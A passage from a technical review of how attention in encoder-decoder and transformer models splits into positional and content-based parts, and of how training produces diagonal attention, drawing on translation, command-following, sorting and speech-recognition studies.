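In the sorting network, $\mu^D_s\cdot\mu^E_t$ was accordingly negligible, and $\Delta h^D_s\cdot\chi^E_x$ dominated the scores. This product matches the letter at each input position with the decoder's remainder, not with its record of the letter just written. This is probably because the last letter doesn't determine the next one. After writing A, the network may need to write a second A, a B or, if the list has no B, a C. The decoder therefore needs information about the rest of the list, which averages by position or by last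 letter cannot capture. Aitken and colleagues illustrate the result with the matrices for one test list and give no percentages.

### Short commands

SCAN is a dataset of simple commands paired with the actions they describe. Aitken and colleagues built an extended version from the verbs "run", "walk" and "jump" and three words that disrupt the one-to-one order between verbs and actions.

| Input | Output | Departure from the diagonal |
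|---|---|---|
| run twice | RUN RUN | The second output needs the verb one place back |
| run left | LTURN RUN | The two outputs are in the opposite order to their input words |
| run and jump | RUN JUMP | "And" has no output, so every later output is one place behind its input word |

Each sequence was 10 to 20 words long and consisted of such commands, with a full stop after each. None of the commands combined two rules, as "jump left twice" does. The recurrent network with attention and the attention-only network both got at least 98% of the output words right.

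In both networks, the product of the position parts made up more than 77% of the largest attention scores, measured by absolute size. Adding $\mu^D_s\cdot\chi^E_x$ and $\mu^D_s\cdot\Delta h^E_t$ raised the share to more than 87%. All three products contain the decoder's temporal component, so together they simplify to

$$a_{st}\approx\mu^D_s\cdot\left(\mu^E_t+\chi^E_x+\Delta h^E_t\right)=\mu^D_s\cdot h^E_t$$

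The decoder contributes only its position to this approximation. The input words raise or lower the scores of the positions where they stand.

### How two networks handle "run twice"

Suppose "run" is the fourth input word and "twice" is the fifth. The attention-only network correctly produces RUN as both outputs 4 and 5.

1. At output 4, the decoder's position vector matches the encoder's fourth. "Run" gets the most weight, and RUN gets the highest score.
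2. At output 5, the position vectors favour input 5, which holds "twice". The encoder has no recurrence, so the state there contains no trace of the verb, and attending to it could not produce RUN.
3. The word-dependent part of the state for "twice" points partly away from the decoder's position vector. Their dot product is negative, which lowers the score of input 5.
4. Input 4 had the second-highest position score and now has the highest total. The decoder attends to "run" again and writes RUN.

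A small change in score can move the peak. In a made-up example, the position vectors give inputs 4, 5 and 6 scores of 9, 10 and 8 at output 5, so the weights are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. If "twice" subtracts 2 from the score of input 5, the weights become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, and the peak moves back one place. The position product still makes up 10 of the 12 units of absolute score at input 5, or 83%. A share of 77% is therefore compatible with words deciding where the peak falls in many rows, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

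The mechanism also needs the previous position to score second highest, above the next position. The raw sine and cosine codes give both neighbours the same score, so training must have produced this asymmetry. Aitken and colleagues isolated the effect in sequences with as many outputs as inputs, which excludes any sequence with "and". They report the same qualitative pattern in the excluded sequences.

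In the recurrent network, by contrast, the encoder's hidden state already contains the verb by the time the encoder reads "twice". The states for "twice" form three clusters, one for each preceding verb, and each cluster lies close to the states for that verb. The encoder has in effect read "run twice" as "run run". In this network's attention matrix, consecutive outputs tend to put their weight on the same state at the end of a command, here the state for "twice".

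Both networks write RUN RUN, but the recurrent network puts its weight on "twice" and the other puts it on "run". The recurrent network's encoder had moved information about the verb into the state for "twice", as the LSTM did with early letters, so someone who saw only the attention matrix might wrongly conclude that the network had ignored the verb. Interpreting an attention matrix requires knowing the architecture, which determines what a state can contain besides its own word.

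### Swaps and shifts

"Left" requires a more flexible adjustment than "twice". At the first output for "run left", the word at the matching position is "run", but the network has to attend to "left", one place ahead. Aitken and colleagues found that the word-dependent part of the state for "left" lowers the word's score when it is at the matching position and raises it when it is further ahead. The attention weight can therefore move forward to "left" at the first output and back to "run" at the second, when "left" is at the matching position. The two rows of the attention matrix form a short reversed diagonal, like the one for "zone économique européenne".

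The input component alone can't make attention depend on distance. It is the same vector wherever "left" appears, so at any one output step it adds the same amount at every position. The dependence has to come mainly from the encoder's remainder, which is why the approximation needs both extra products.

"And" has a negative effect on its own score at every distance, as "twice" does, because no output ever needs it. Each "and" also puts all later input words one more place ahead of their outputs, so the offset grows over a sequence. The networks partly handle this offset through position. The peak of $\mu^D_s\cdot\mu^E_t$ moves from $t=s$ to later input positions as the output proceeds, closely following the average offset in the training data. Because position alone can only supply that average, the shift is wrong for a sequence with no "and", and the word-dependent products have to correct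 it.

In translation from English to French, the shift goes the other way. The French sentences in the training data were about 20% longer than the English ones, so the twelfth French word corresponds on average to about the tenth English word. The peak of the position product gradually shifts toward earlier input positions relative to the diagonal. It also becomes flatter later in the sentence, so other parts of the score can move the attention weight more easily.

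### What remains of position in translation

Aitken and colleagues trained their translation networks on fewer than 2 million sentence pairs from an English-French dataset of more than 30 million. They treated each word as one token and kept only sentences of up to 15 tokens. The attention matrices are close to diagonal, but depart from it where the two languages order words differently and where one English word corresponds to several French words.

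The position vectors of encoder and decoder still trace similar curves. But the matrix they would produce on their own is much less diagonal than in the command task, and the diagonal is clearest at the start of the sentence. None of the nine products dominates the scores. The position product is the largest only at early steps in the recurrent network. This makes sense because the offsets between matching words differ from sentence to sentence and add up within each one, so position becomes a less reliable guide later in the sentence.

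The network relies less on position to find the input word, but it keeps more of the dictionary part of the mechanism, which links a word to its translations. The readout vectors for "la", "le" and "les" all have their largest dot product with the input component of "the".

Aitken and colleagues also took all the encoder hidden states for one input word and calculated how much subtracting the temporal component reduces their variance.

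| Task | Recurrent network with attention | Attention-only network |
|---|---|---|
| Extended SCAN | 90% | 95% |
| English to French | 8% | 25% |

In the command task, an average effect of position accounts for almost all the variance among states for the same word. In translation, most of the variance remains after subtracting this effect. Some of the remainder in the recurrent network probably comes from the surrounding words. In the attention-only network, each encoder state depends only on one word and its position, so position accounts for all the variance among states for a given word. Subtracting the average effect removes only a quarter of that variance because position affects different words differently. The low figure therefore shows that a sum of a position part and a word part describes these states badly, not that position has little influence on them.

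### Comparing each matrix with the average

These results suggest a test that needs only the attention weights. The test is to average the attention matrices for many inputs of the same length, entry by entry, and measure how far each matrix is from the average. Every matrix is nearly the same as the average in the letters-to-numbers task, and most are close to it in the command task. In the sorting task, the average spreads attention evenly and resembles none of the individual matrices. In all the tasks that Aitken and colleagues studied, closeness to the average was associated with a large position product.

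Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, turned this comparison into a score for each attention head. With $N$ matrices of $T$ rows and $T$ columns, and $\bar\alpha_{st}$ for the average weight, the score is the variance around the average matrix:

$$v=\frac{1}{(N-1)\,T^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{s,t}\left(\alpha^{(n)}_{st}-\bar\alpha_{st}\right)^2$$

A perfect diagonal that never changes scores 0. A head that sorts lists of four letters and always puts all its weight on the correct letter scores about 0.19 if every order is equally common.

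The score also falls when a head spreads its weight more evenly, even if the words still determine where the weight goes. Suppose the sorting head puts only 0.4 of its weight on the right letter and 0.2 on each of the others. The words still fully determine its weights, but its score falls to 0.0075, 25 times lower. A head that always spreads its weight evenly scores 0, like the perfect diagonal. Li and colleagues found that the low-variance heads they selected tended to spread their weight more evenly. On a scale where 1 means an even spread, these heads averaged 0.84, against 0.68 for other heads in the same layers. The score is therefore best used to compare heads whose weights are about equally concentrated.

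The inputs also have to vary enough, because if every test sentence starts with "the", a head that attends to "the" will appear to attend to position 1. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, dealt with this by feeding random prompts to three language models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Some heads put most of their weight a fixed number of tokens back, from 0 to more than 500, which gives a shifted diagonal. The diagonals persisted on the random prompts, which is good evidence that they don't depend on the text.

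### Replacing matrices with their average

A more direct test is to replace a head's attention matrix with its average and measure how much worse the network performs. Halfway through training small language models, Li and colleagues did this to the quarter of the heads with the lowest variance. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 0.77%. The increase was nearly twice as large when they chose the heads at random, with the same number in each layer.

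That loss was small partly because the rest of the network adapted. When Li and colleagues replaced the heads after training, perplexity rose by 8.2%. This increase better measures how much the trained model relied on variation in those weights. In the larger Qwen3-4B, they replaced 10% of the heads without further training, and accuracy on five tasks fell by an average of 0.37 percentage points.

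In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested six versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which are transformer encoders without a decoder. They replaced every attention matrix with its average across inputs, froze the models, and trained small classifiers on the resulting states. Performance fell by 8% on average, and the better models lost more. In the smaller RoBERTa model, accuracy at labeling parts of speech stayed at 0.93, while the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 0.47 to 0.31. About 90% of the average matrices had a diagonal pattern, so most heads tended to attend by position, but some tasks depended heavily on departures from that tendency.

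These replacements all concern self-attention, and the evidence on cross-attention suggests the opposite. In *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, You, Sun and Iyyer (2020) trained translation transformers whose attention weights follow a fixed bell curve around a chosen position. For self-attention, they centred the curve on the current token or one of its neighbours. For cross-attention, they multiplied the output position by the average ratio of source to target length and centred the curves on or next to the result. This is a diagonal with the same kind of length correction that Aitken and colleagues found in the position product. The table gives BLEU scores.

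| Translation task | All attention learned | Fixed self-attention | Fixed self- and cross-attention | One learned cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, small dataset | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| English to Japanese, small dataset | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| English to German, large dataset | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| English to French, large dataset | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

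Fixing self-attention lowered the score only slightly. Fixing cross-attention as well lowered it by another 3.5 points for French and 10.1 for Japanese. Japanese word order differs from English much more than French word order does, which is a natural explanation for the gap, but the amount of data and the size of the model matter too. For German, the extra drop was 9.2 points with the small dataset and model and 4.6 with the large ones. A network with fixed self-attention throughout and a single learned cross-attention head in its final layer recovers much of the drop (last column).

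You et al. trained each of these networks from scratch with its fixed attention weights, so their results show how well a network can translate with a purely positional diagonal, not how much an ordinary network relies on one. A length-corrected diagonal is still clearly a poor substitute for learned cross-attention, including between languages with similar word order.

### Separating position from content in larger models

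Aitken and colleagues got their translation results from networks much simpler than a full transformer, with one attention head and no self-attention, and used sentences of at most 15 tokens. Most later work on position and content in trained attention is on language models without a separate encoder, but it helps to show which of Aitken and colleagues' findings are likely to hold in full transformers.

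Cheng and colleagues explain the shifted diagonals in a way that closely resembles the letters-to-numbers result. In the heads concerned, the queries and keys point in nearly the same direction for every token before rotary encoding turns them. The words therefore barely affect the scores, and the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is approximately

$$a_{ij}\approx\sum_{l}A_l\cos\big(\theta_l(i-j)+\varphi_l\big)$$

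where the $\theta_l$ are the fixed rotary frequencies, and the sizes $A_l$ and phases $\varphi_l$ hardly vary between tokens. Unlike the similar sum for sine and cosine codes, this one has phases, so the cosines can line up at a distance other than zero and shift the diagonal. Cheng and colleagues found that the high and medium frequencies produce the peak and the low ones contribute little.

Other heads depend on content. In the Gemma 2 model that Urrutia and colleagues tested with block swaps, the positional heads were mostly in the early layers and the content-based ones mostly in the late layers. They also studied finding the last occurrence of a repeated symbol, which neither kind of head can do alone because it takes content to identify the occurrences and position to select the last one. A single head can do it if one of its rotary frequencies is zero, so that distance doesn't affect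 content matching, and another gives more weight to recent positions. The attention-only network handles "twice" with a similar mixture, in which one word can override a positional preference.

A head can be positional and still have a different matrix for each input. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on sequences in which a number gives the distance to count back. The head attends two places back from a 2 and four places back from a 4, whatever tokens are there. By their definition such a head is positional, because shuffling the attended tokens leaves its scores unchanged. But the average-matrix test would classify it as input-dependent, since the numbers vary between inputs. In terms of the nine products, its weights depend on the word that attends and the position that receives the weight. A large distance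 from the average matrix therefore shows only that some words influence the weights, while shuffling the attended tokens shows whether the influence comes from those tokens.

The distinction matters for long inputs. The same paper compares counting back with a letter-matching task, in which each pair of letters leads to an earlier pair that starts with the right letter. The model trained on the letter task stayed above 90% accuracy on inputs up to 53 times the training length, while the model trained on the number task barely worked on longer inputs. The paper's explanation is that longer inputs crowd the position arrows on their circle. With $n$ arrows of length 1, the gap between the best score and the next is at most about $2\pi^2/n^2$, which is 0.002 for 100 positions. Letters occupy a fixed number of directions, so adding positions doesn't crowd them in the same way.

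GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, answering without a reasoning stage, showed the same difference on simplified versions of the tasks. At a length of 100, all three were right less than 10% of the time when they had to count back and more than 65% when they had to match letters. This is weaker evidence about mechanism because Urrutia and colleagues measured only these models' answers.

Attention can also be compared with an average by word pair. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) averages the attention between each pair of token types, such as from "was" to "October", wherever the two occur. A head that always links the same kinds of words is close to this average but may be far from the average by position. A head that always attends to the previous token is close to the average by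 position but may be far from the word-pair average. The heads that the paper ranks farthest from the word-pair average include positional heads and heads that copy patterns from earlier in the text. Using both averages separates the effects of position and vocabulary, and the attention that neither average predicts depends on the particular text.

### Matching positions stored in word states

*An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) is the closest later study to the original setting. It analyses a full encoder-decoder transformer with two layers on each side and eight heads per layer. The network's input defines some symbols as colours, gives an example of a function, and asks a question. With A as red, B as blue and D as pink, the example "A S D = pink red" shows that S reverses the order of its two arguments, so the answer to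 "B S A" is "red blue". The network got 98% of new problems right.

The network chooses each output mainly with two cross-attention heads. One moves through the example's answer from left to right, so its weights form a diagonal within that stretch of the input. At the first output, it attends to "pink", whose encoder state records that pink's symbol, D, was the third item in "A S D". The other head then attends to a colour whose state records the same position in the question. Red's symbol, A, is the third item in "B S A", so the head attends to "red" and the network outputs "red".

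The second head computes its scores by comparing positions, which earlier layers have copied into the states of other tokens. In a plot, it appears to match content, because its weight goes to the next colour of the answer, wherever that colour is, so its matrix changes from problem to problem. Neither the average matrix nor a shuffle of the encoder states would reveal that it compares positions, because the stored positions would move with the states.

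Tang and colleagues confirmed the explanation by swapping the position information of A and B at the point where the encoder first copies it, while keeping the decoder's side of the comparison fixed. The second head's attention moved from "red" to "blue", as predicted. They have not shown that the swap fully changes the written answer, because several other heads do similar work and would need the same edit.

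## How training produces the match between positions

Aitken and colleagues found the matching position curves in networks that had finished training. During training, the loss depends only on the probability the network gives each correct output word, although some speech systems add a loss that rewards a diagonal attention matrix. The training data do not mark which input position an output came from. Something in ordinary training must therefore favour the right input position before the network attends to it. In *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) argue that this is the network's knowledge of which input words translate to which output words.

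### Word knowledge comes first

Early in training, the attention weights are nearly even, so the context vector does not show where each word stood. The network can still learn which output words tend to appear when a given input word is in the sentence. Once it has learned that "Haus" often appears with "house", attending to "Haus" raises the probability of "house" and lowers the loss. Training then increases the weight on the position of "Haus".

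Snell and colleagues measure word knowledge with a probe. They replace the context vector with a single encoder state and record the probability of the correct word $y_s$:

$$\beta_{st} = P\left(y_s \mid h^D_s,\; c_s = h^E_t\right)$$

$\beta_{st}$ is the probability the network would give the correct word $y_s$ if it attended only to position $t$. If the state at $t$ contains information only about the input word at that position, $\beta_{st}$ shows how strongly the network links that word to $y_s$. Calculating $\beta_{st}$ requires the correct output, so it is available during training but not when the network translates a new sentence.

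The softmax formula shows how word knowledge can move attention. When the attention score $a_{st}$ changes slightly, the log-probability of the correct word changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \log P(y_s)}{\partial a_{st}} = \alpha_{st}\; g_s\cdot\left(h^E_t - c_s\right)$$

where $g_s$ is the direction in which a small change to the context vector raises that log-probability fastest. Training raises the score of a position if its state would help more than the current average does. If the output layer can't yet tell one word from another, no position helps more than the rest in any consistent way, and the scores have nothing to follow.

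### Two passes of IBM Model 1

Researchers at IBM used a similar process to learn word translations long before neural translation. *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1993) describes five models that assign a probability to each possible word-by-word alignment of two sentences. The simplest, IBM Model 1, ignores word order. It starts with equal translation probabilities and improves them in repeated passes over the sentence pairs. Each pass divides every output word among the input words in its sentence pair, in proportion to the current probabilities, then adds up the shares for each word pair and converts the totals into new probabilities.

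Suppose the training data consist of "das Haus / the house" and "das Buch / the book", two of the three pairs in an exercise from Koehn's *DIL Tutorial 5* (2006). In the first pass, each English word is split equally between the two German words in its pair. "Das" gets half of "the" twice, half of "house" and half of "book". These add up to 2, so its new probabilities are 0.5 for "the" and 0.25 each for "house" and "book". "Haus" gets half of "the" and half of "house", so each has a probability of 0.5.

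In the second pass, "house" has a probability of 0.5 given "Haus" and 0.25 given "das". Model 1 therefore assigns 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds, of "house" to "Haus" and one third to "das". It still divides "the" evenly, because "the" has a probability of 0.5 given either word.

| German word | Pass | the | house | book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| das | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| das | 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
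| Haus | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Haus | 2 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0 |

"The" starts to move in the third pass, when "das" gets 58% of it. By then "Haus" has committed more of its probability to "house", which leaves less for "the". ("Buch" behaves like "Haus", with "book" in place of "house".)

The shares correspond to attention weights, and the translation probabilities correspond to the probe. Snell and colleagues derive the connection for a simplified network with even attention, in which each encoder state is just a vector for its word and the output layer ignores the decoder state. When training starts, the probability of translating input word $i$ as output word $o$ changes at a rate proportional to

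$$C_{io} - \text{the average of } C_{io'} \text{ over all output words } o'$$

where $C_{io}$ is the total that Model 1 collects for the two words in its first pass. The result holds in the limit of very long word vectors. For "Haus", the totals are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the network begins by making "the" and "house" equally more likely and "book" less likely.

### Predicting attention without attention

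If word knowledge comes first, a network should acquire it even when its attention can't change. Snell and colleagues trained LSTM encoder-decoders with one attention head, then trained the same architecture with the attention weights fixed to be equal across input positions. They checked whether the input position that the normal network weighted most heavily ranked in the top 5% by the fixed-attention network's probe. In a sentence of 20 tokens or fewer, only the probe's top position passes this test.

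| Translation data | Probe from frozen network | Probe from the normal network itself | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi30k, image captions | 31% | 49% | 7% |
| IWSLT14, talks | 36% | 55% | 7% |
| News commentary, Italian to Portuguese | 29% | 52% | 6% |

The frozen network never learned to attend, so its word knowledge can't have come from good attention. To put the 31% in context, Snell and colleagues retrained the normal network from a different random seed and found when the agreement between its attention weights and the original network's first exceeded that level. At that point on Multi30k, it predicted 43% of tokens correctly, compared with 66% at the end of training. On IWSLT14, the figures were 36% and 67%. The frozen probe is about as informative as the attention of a partly trained network.

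The figures have two weaknesses. The table gives the highest agreement with the frozen probe, but agreement rose to that value and then fell as training continued. The probe also predicts which position gets the most attention in a row much better than it predicts how all the positions rank. When Snell and colleagues compared the full rankings, the correlation (1 would mean identical rankings) was only about 0.08 on Multi30k and 0.09 on IWSLT14.

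They also tested the opposite order on six text-classification datasets, training only the attention layer and leaving everything else at its random starting values. The resulting attention matched normal attention 8% to 19% of the time, compared with 18% to 65% for the probe from even attention, and it matched less often than the probe on every dataset. *Understanding Attention Training via Output Relevance* (2020), which appears to be an earlier anonymous draft of the study, found that during normal training on Multi30k, a similar probe began to agree with the final attention weights before the network's own attention weights did, averaged over 50 runs.

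### When the data hide the dictionary

The account also predicts, surprisingly, that copying can be harder to learn when every sequence contains the same words. Snell and colleagues trained a network to copy sequences that each contained the same 40 words once, in random order. Across 20 random seeds, the network sometimes failed to learn the task. When they instead drew 40 words from a vocabulary of 60 for each sequence, all 20 runs succeeded and learning was generally faster. One of the researchers had expected the first task to be easy every time, so the failures are stronger evidence for the account than if it had been fitted to them afterwards.

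If every example contains the same 40 words, each input word always occurs with every output word. Model 1 would give each input word a probability of 1/40 for every output word, and further passes would not change these probabilities. A network that attends evenly to all positions has the same problem, because the average of the word vectors is the same for every sequence.

When each input is 40 words drawn from 60, a word in the input is always in the output too, but any other given word is in the output only 39 times out of 59, or 66%. After one pass of Model 1, a word has a 2.5% probability of translating as itself and about a 1.7% probability of translating as each other word. This small difference is enough for later passes to build on.

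Snell and colleagues then mixed sequences containing words 1 to 40 with sequences containing words 41 to 80. Attention spread evenly over the input words was enough to identify which set a sequence came from, but not which input word matched which output word. The network again sometimes failed to learn. So co-occurrence has to distinguish the words within a sentence, not just one sentence from another.

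The draft gives counts for the original failure. Eleven of 20 runs copied at least 90% of the words correctly after 200 training steps, and nine did not. Some of these nine may only have been slow, but the control runs all reached 90% in the same number of steps. (In the draft, the control sequences drew their words from the same 40 with repeats allowed, which also makes the word counts vary.)

### More heads give more starting points

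Some networks learned to copy even though they could not get a dictionary from co-occurrence. The starting values of the attention matrix seem to explain much of the difference between networks that learned and those that didn't. Snell and colleagues called starting values good if a one-head network learned the task from them, and bad otherwise. They then trained networks with eight heads. Those with eight bad starts usually failed, those with one good start among the eight usually learned, and those with eight random starts almost always learned.

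A single head can represent the solution, so the extra heads helped by making training more likely to find it. If 45% of starts are bad, as the draft's nine failures in 20 suggest, eight independent starts would all be bad only about 0.2% of the time. The draft also tested every combination drawn from five good and five bad starts. Of the 31 combinations with only bad starts, 22 failed, compared with 19 of the 992 that included a good start. The other nine all-bad combinations succeeded, so extra heads don't help only by raising the chance of a good start.

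### Where the two-stage account fails

The best attention weights don't always favour the position with the highest probe value. Snell and colleagues give an example with three positions. Putting all the weight on the first gives the correct word a probability of one third. Putting it all on either of the others gives the correct word less than 1%, because each strongly favours a different wrong word. Splitting the weight evenly between those two makes their errors cancel and raises the probability to about 0.86, so the best weights put nothing on the first position. Such cases don't seem to dominate in practice. In a simplified translation model for which they could calculate the best weights, the top position passed the 5% test against the probe 53% of the time.

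The account also assumes that information about a word stays in the encoder state at its position. Snell and colleagues tested this by training a network to detect one keyword in a sequence of 40 words, again keeping attention equal across all positions. At first, the probe was highest at the keyword's position. After long training, it was highest at the last position, because the LSTM had carried the information there, as it did with the early letters in the exception to the diagonal. The assumption is therefore more reasonable early in training than late. Snell and colleagues accept that the assumption is false but defend it as a useful approximation.

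Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021), in *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering*, examined what translation models produced at different points in training. For the first 500 steps, a transformer translating English into Russian used only the ten most frequent target tokens. It then produced common phrases with little connection to the source. The source's estimated contribution to each prediction fell during this period and rose afterwards. The model thus learned something about the output language before it learned to translate words. The simplified network of Snell and colleagues could not show this because it ignores the decoder state.

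Next, the translations became nearly word-by-word, in the source order, and more complex reordering followed slowly. In the second half of training, BLEU rose by only 0.4 while the word order kept moving away from the source order. Voita and colleagues found the same stages in an LSTM encoder-decoder and a decoder-only transformer. One would expect these stages if networks learn a rough diagonal first and departures from it later. But Voita and colleagues measured word order in the translations, not attention weights, and a model can produce source-order text without a clear diagonal in any particular head.

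### A proof that the order matters

*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) proves that the order of learning matters on a small problem, in which a one-layer transformer must learn from labelled strings to detect whether a string contains a particular symbol. One set of weights determines how much attention each symbol gets, and another determines how each symbol affects the answer.

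They showed that the network can reach any desired accuracy if it is trained with one step on the output weights, then one large step on the attention weights, and then further steps on the output weights. If a single attention step comes first, starting from even attention, the network fails for at least one target symbol, however well the output weights are trained afterwards. In experiments with 50 symbols, the network classified every test string correctly when the output weights were trained first, and 76% of them when the attention weights were trained first. This follows from the gradient formula, in which the attention weights get no signal about the target symbol until the output weights separate it from the others.

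Han and Ghoshdastidar also tried the output-first plan on five other small tasks, and it matched ordinary joint training on four of them. In the fifth, a four-head network had to detect whether a string contains both of two target symbols. The output-first plan reached 93% accuracy, compared with 99% for joint training and 94% for training only the attention weights. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that training only the attention weights worked this well because the random output weights of some heads already favoured a target symbol, which gave attention a signal from the start. Extra heads help in permutation copying in a similar way, although here the useful starting values were in the output weights.

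In longer training, attention may also alternate between sharper and more even weights. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds these cycles on both synthetic sequences and realistic data. The two-stage account is therefore best read as describing only how attention starts to learn.

### How word knowledge can produce a positional rule

Words have no influence on the attention scores in the trained letters-to-numbers network, even if word knowledge guides attention during training. A likely explanation is that word knowledge provides the training signal from which the network learns a rule based on position. This is an inference from the results of Snell and colleagues and of Aitken and colleagues, and neither group tests it.

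The network can learn the dictionary from the letters-to-numbers data while its attention is still even. It can learn that A means 1, for example, because sequences with more As have more 1s. For sequences of 18 letters, the first-pass total of Model 1 averages 2.22 for A with 1 and 1.89 for A with 2.

Suppose the seventh output should be 1. About six of the 18 input positions hold an A, and training raises the attention scores of all six or so. In the next sequence the seventh output may be 3, and training instead raises the scores of the positions that hold C. Only position 7 holds the right letter in every sequence.

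Suppose, for illustration, that $g_s\cdot h^E_t$ is +2 at a position with the right letter and −1 at a position with either wrong letter. Position 7 always has the right letter, so it averages +2. Every other position has the right letter a third of the time, so it averages 0. The context vector is the mean of $h^E_t$ over all 18 positions, so its dot product with $g_s$ averages 2/18, or about 0.11. Subtracting this leaves an average push of 1.89 at position 7 and −0.11 at every other position, before multiplying by the attention weight.

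The decoder can't turn this into a search for the right letter, because its earlier outputs don't indicate whether the seventh will be 1, 2 or 3. But its state does contain a position signal, so the consistent part of the training signal can make the decoder's position vector at step 7 more similar to the encoder's at position 7. The same happens at every other step. The resulting diagonal doesn't depend on the words, although the network needed information about them to learn it.

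The same explanation fits the sorting task. On average, no input position has an advantage in this task, but the decoder has information about which letter should come next, so training can strengthen a match with content rather than with position.

However, a consistent training signal isn't always enough for a network to learn which positions match. Snell and colleagues trained an LSTM network to rearrange 40 words using the same random shuffle for every sequence, so each output always came from the same input position. Evenly spread attention reveals the dictionary just as well here as it does for copying in order, and the average push would be just as consistent. Yet the network always failed to learn the shuffle, while networks that copied in order always reached perfect accuracy within 300 steps.

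Snell and colleagues attribute this to a built-in tendency of LSTMs to learn attention that moves steadily through the input. The position curves suggest a more specific reason, though no one has tested it on this task. Neighbouring positions have similar vectors, so the network can match all the positions together by lining up two smooth curves. For a random shuffle, it must learn 40 matches with no such regularity. Training may therefore favour a diagonal partly because the network can represent it easily.

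### When position wins over content

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this explanation. Its sequences contain some filler tokens, a trigger, an answer, the same number of filler tokens, and the trigger again. A one-layer transformer then has to predict the answer again. It can find the answer by looking for the token after the first trigger, or by using position, because the answer is always at position $(T+1)/2$ in an input of $T$ tokens.

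The value matrix was trained for one step with attention spread evenly, and then the query and key weights were trained for one step. The second step added a positional rule and a content rule to the attention scores at the same time. When every stretch had three filler tokens, a strong link from position 9 to position 5 dominated. When the number varied from three to eight, each length had its own, weaker positional link. The content rule was the same at every length, so it kept its strength and dominated instead.

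Kawata and colleagues summarise the variety of the training data with the ratio

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

where $q_\ell$ is the share of sequences with $\ell$ filler tokens in each stretch. A single length gives a ratio of 1, and equal shares of the lengths from three to eight give about 0.27. They prove that the content rule wins when the ratio is small enough, and that a large ratio produces a network that fails on some sequences with two unequal stretches of filler. The more different triggers there are, the smaller the ratio has to be, because each trigger then supplies only part of the signal for the content rule. A three-layer transformer with ordinary joint training showed the same change, though less sharply.

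This supports the idea that a network can learn what tokens contribute under even attention and then use that signal to learn a positional rule. The support is indirect, since the network has no separate encoder and every position has its own unrelated vector. Varying the lengths should also have a different effect when the match is a plain diagonal. In the copying task of Kawata and colleagues, the answer's position changes with the length, but in the letters-to-numbers task output 7 goes with input 7 at every length, so mixing lengths doesn't weaken the positional link.

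The amount of data can also decide between position and content. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, analysed one self-attention layer that learns to imitate a target attention matrix of the form

$$(1-\omega)\times\text{content-based weights} + \omega\times\text{fixed positional weights}$$

They calculated the solution with the lowest training loss for very long token vectors, with the number of examples proportional to their length. For a sizeable range of $\omega$, this solution is positional when there are few examples per vector entry and switches abruptly to content-based when there are more. With a larger $\omega$, the switch requires more data because the content-based part of the target is harder to detect.

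In the most closely tested example, with $\omega$ at 0.3, the positional solution generalised worse than a linear layer that learns one fixed matrix. Attention did better than this baseline only after it had switched to matching by content and had enough data. On a task that depends partly on content, positional attention can therefore be a sign of too little data rather than a good fit to the task.

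The model is very simple, with two-token sentences in that example, shared query and key weights, and no learned values. Cui and colleagues also analyze which solutions exist, not how training moves between them. They usually started gradient descent close to the solution they wanted to study. From random starting values, it could reach either solution or get stuck in another one, so their result doesn't show that a network learns position first and content later within a single training run.

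## How speech systems impose and use a diagonal

Translation networks have to learn how much word order differs between two languages, but in speech recognition and speech synthesis, sound and text almost always follow the same order. In a recording of "good morning", for example, "good" comes before "morning" in both the audio and the transcript. Designers can therefore build a diagonal into the network instead of relying on training to produce it.

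A speech recogniser takes frames, which are short slices of sound, as input, so each output token spans many columns of the attention matrix. A synthesiser takes text as input and outputs frames, so each text token spans many rows.

### Scores that use the previous weights

Chorowski, Bahdanau and colleagues (2015), in *Attention-Based Models for Speech Recognition*, adapted the original attention model for translation to recognise phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. They expected a problem with similar sounds. If two stretches of a recording have nearly the same encoder states, a score based only on content gives them nearly the same weight, wherever they are. Their solution was to let the score depend on the previous row of attention weights:

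$$a_{st}=w^\top\tanh\left(Wh^D_{s-1}+Vh^E_t+Uf_{st}+b\right),\qquad f_s=F*\alpha_{s-1}$$

Without the term $Uf_{st}$, this is the translation model's small scoring network, where $W$, $V$, $w$ and $b$ are learned. The star is a convolution, which slides ten learned filters, each 201 frames wide, along the previous weights. The vector $f_{st}$ holds the ten results at frame $t$. A filter could, for instance, shift the previous weights three frames to the right, which would let the network raise the scores just ahead of the last position, though the formula also allows jumps backwards.

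This location-aware attention lowered the phoneme error rate only from 18.7% to 18.0% on TIMIT, a collection of short English sentences read aloud. Chorowski and colleagues were surprised that the content-only network had already learned a clean forward diagonal. Repeated sounds in a short sentence did not disrupt its alignment.

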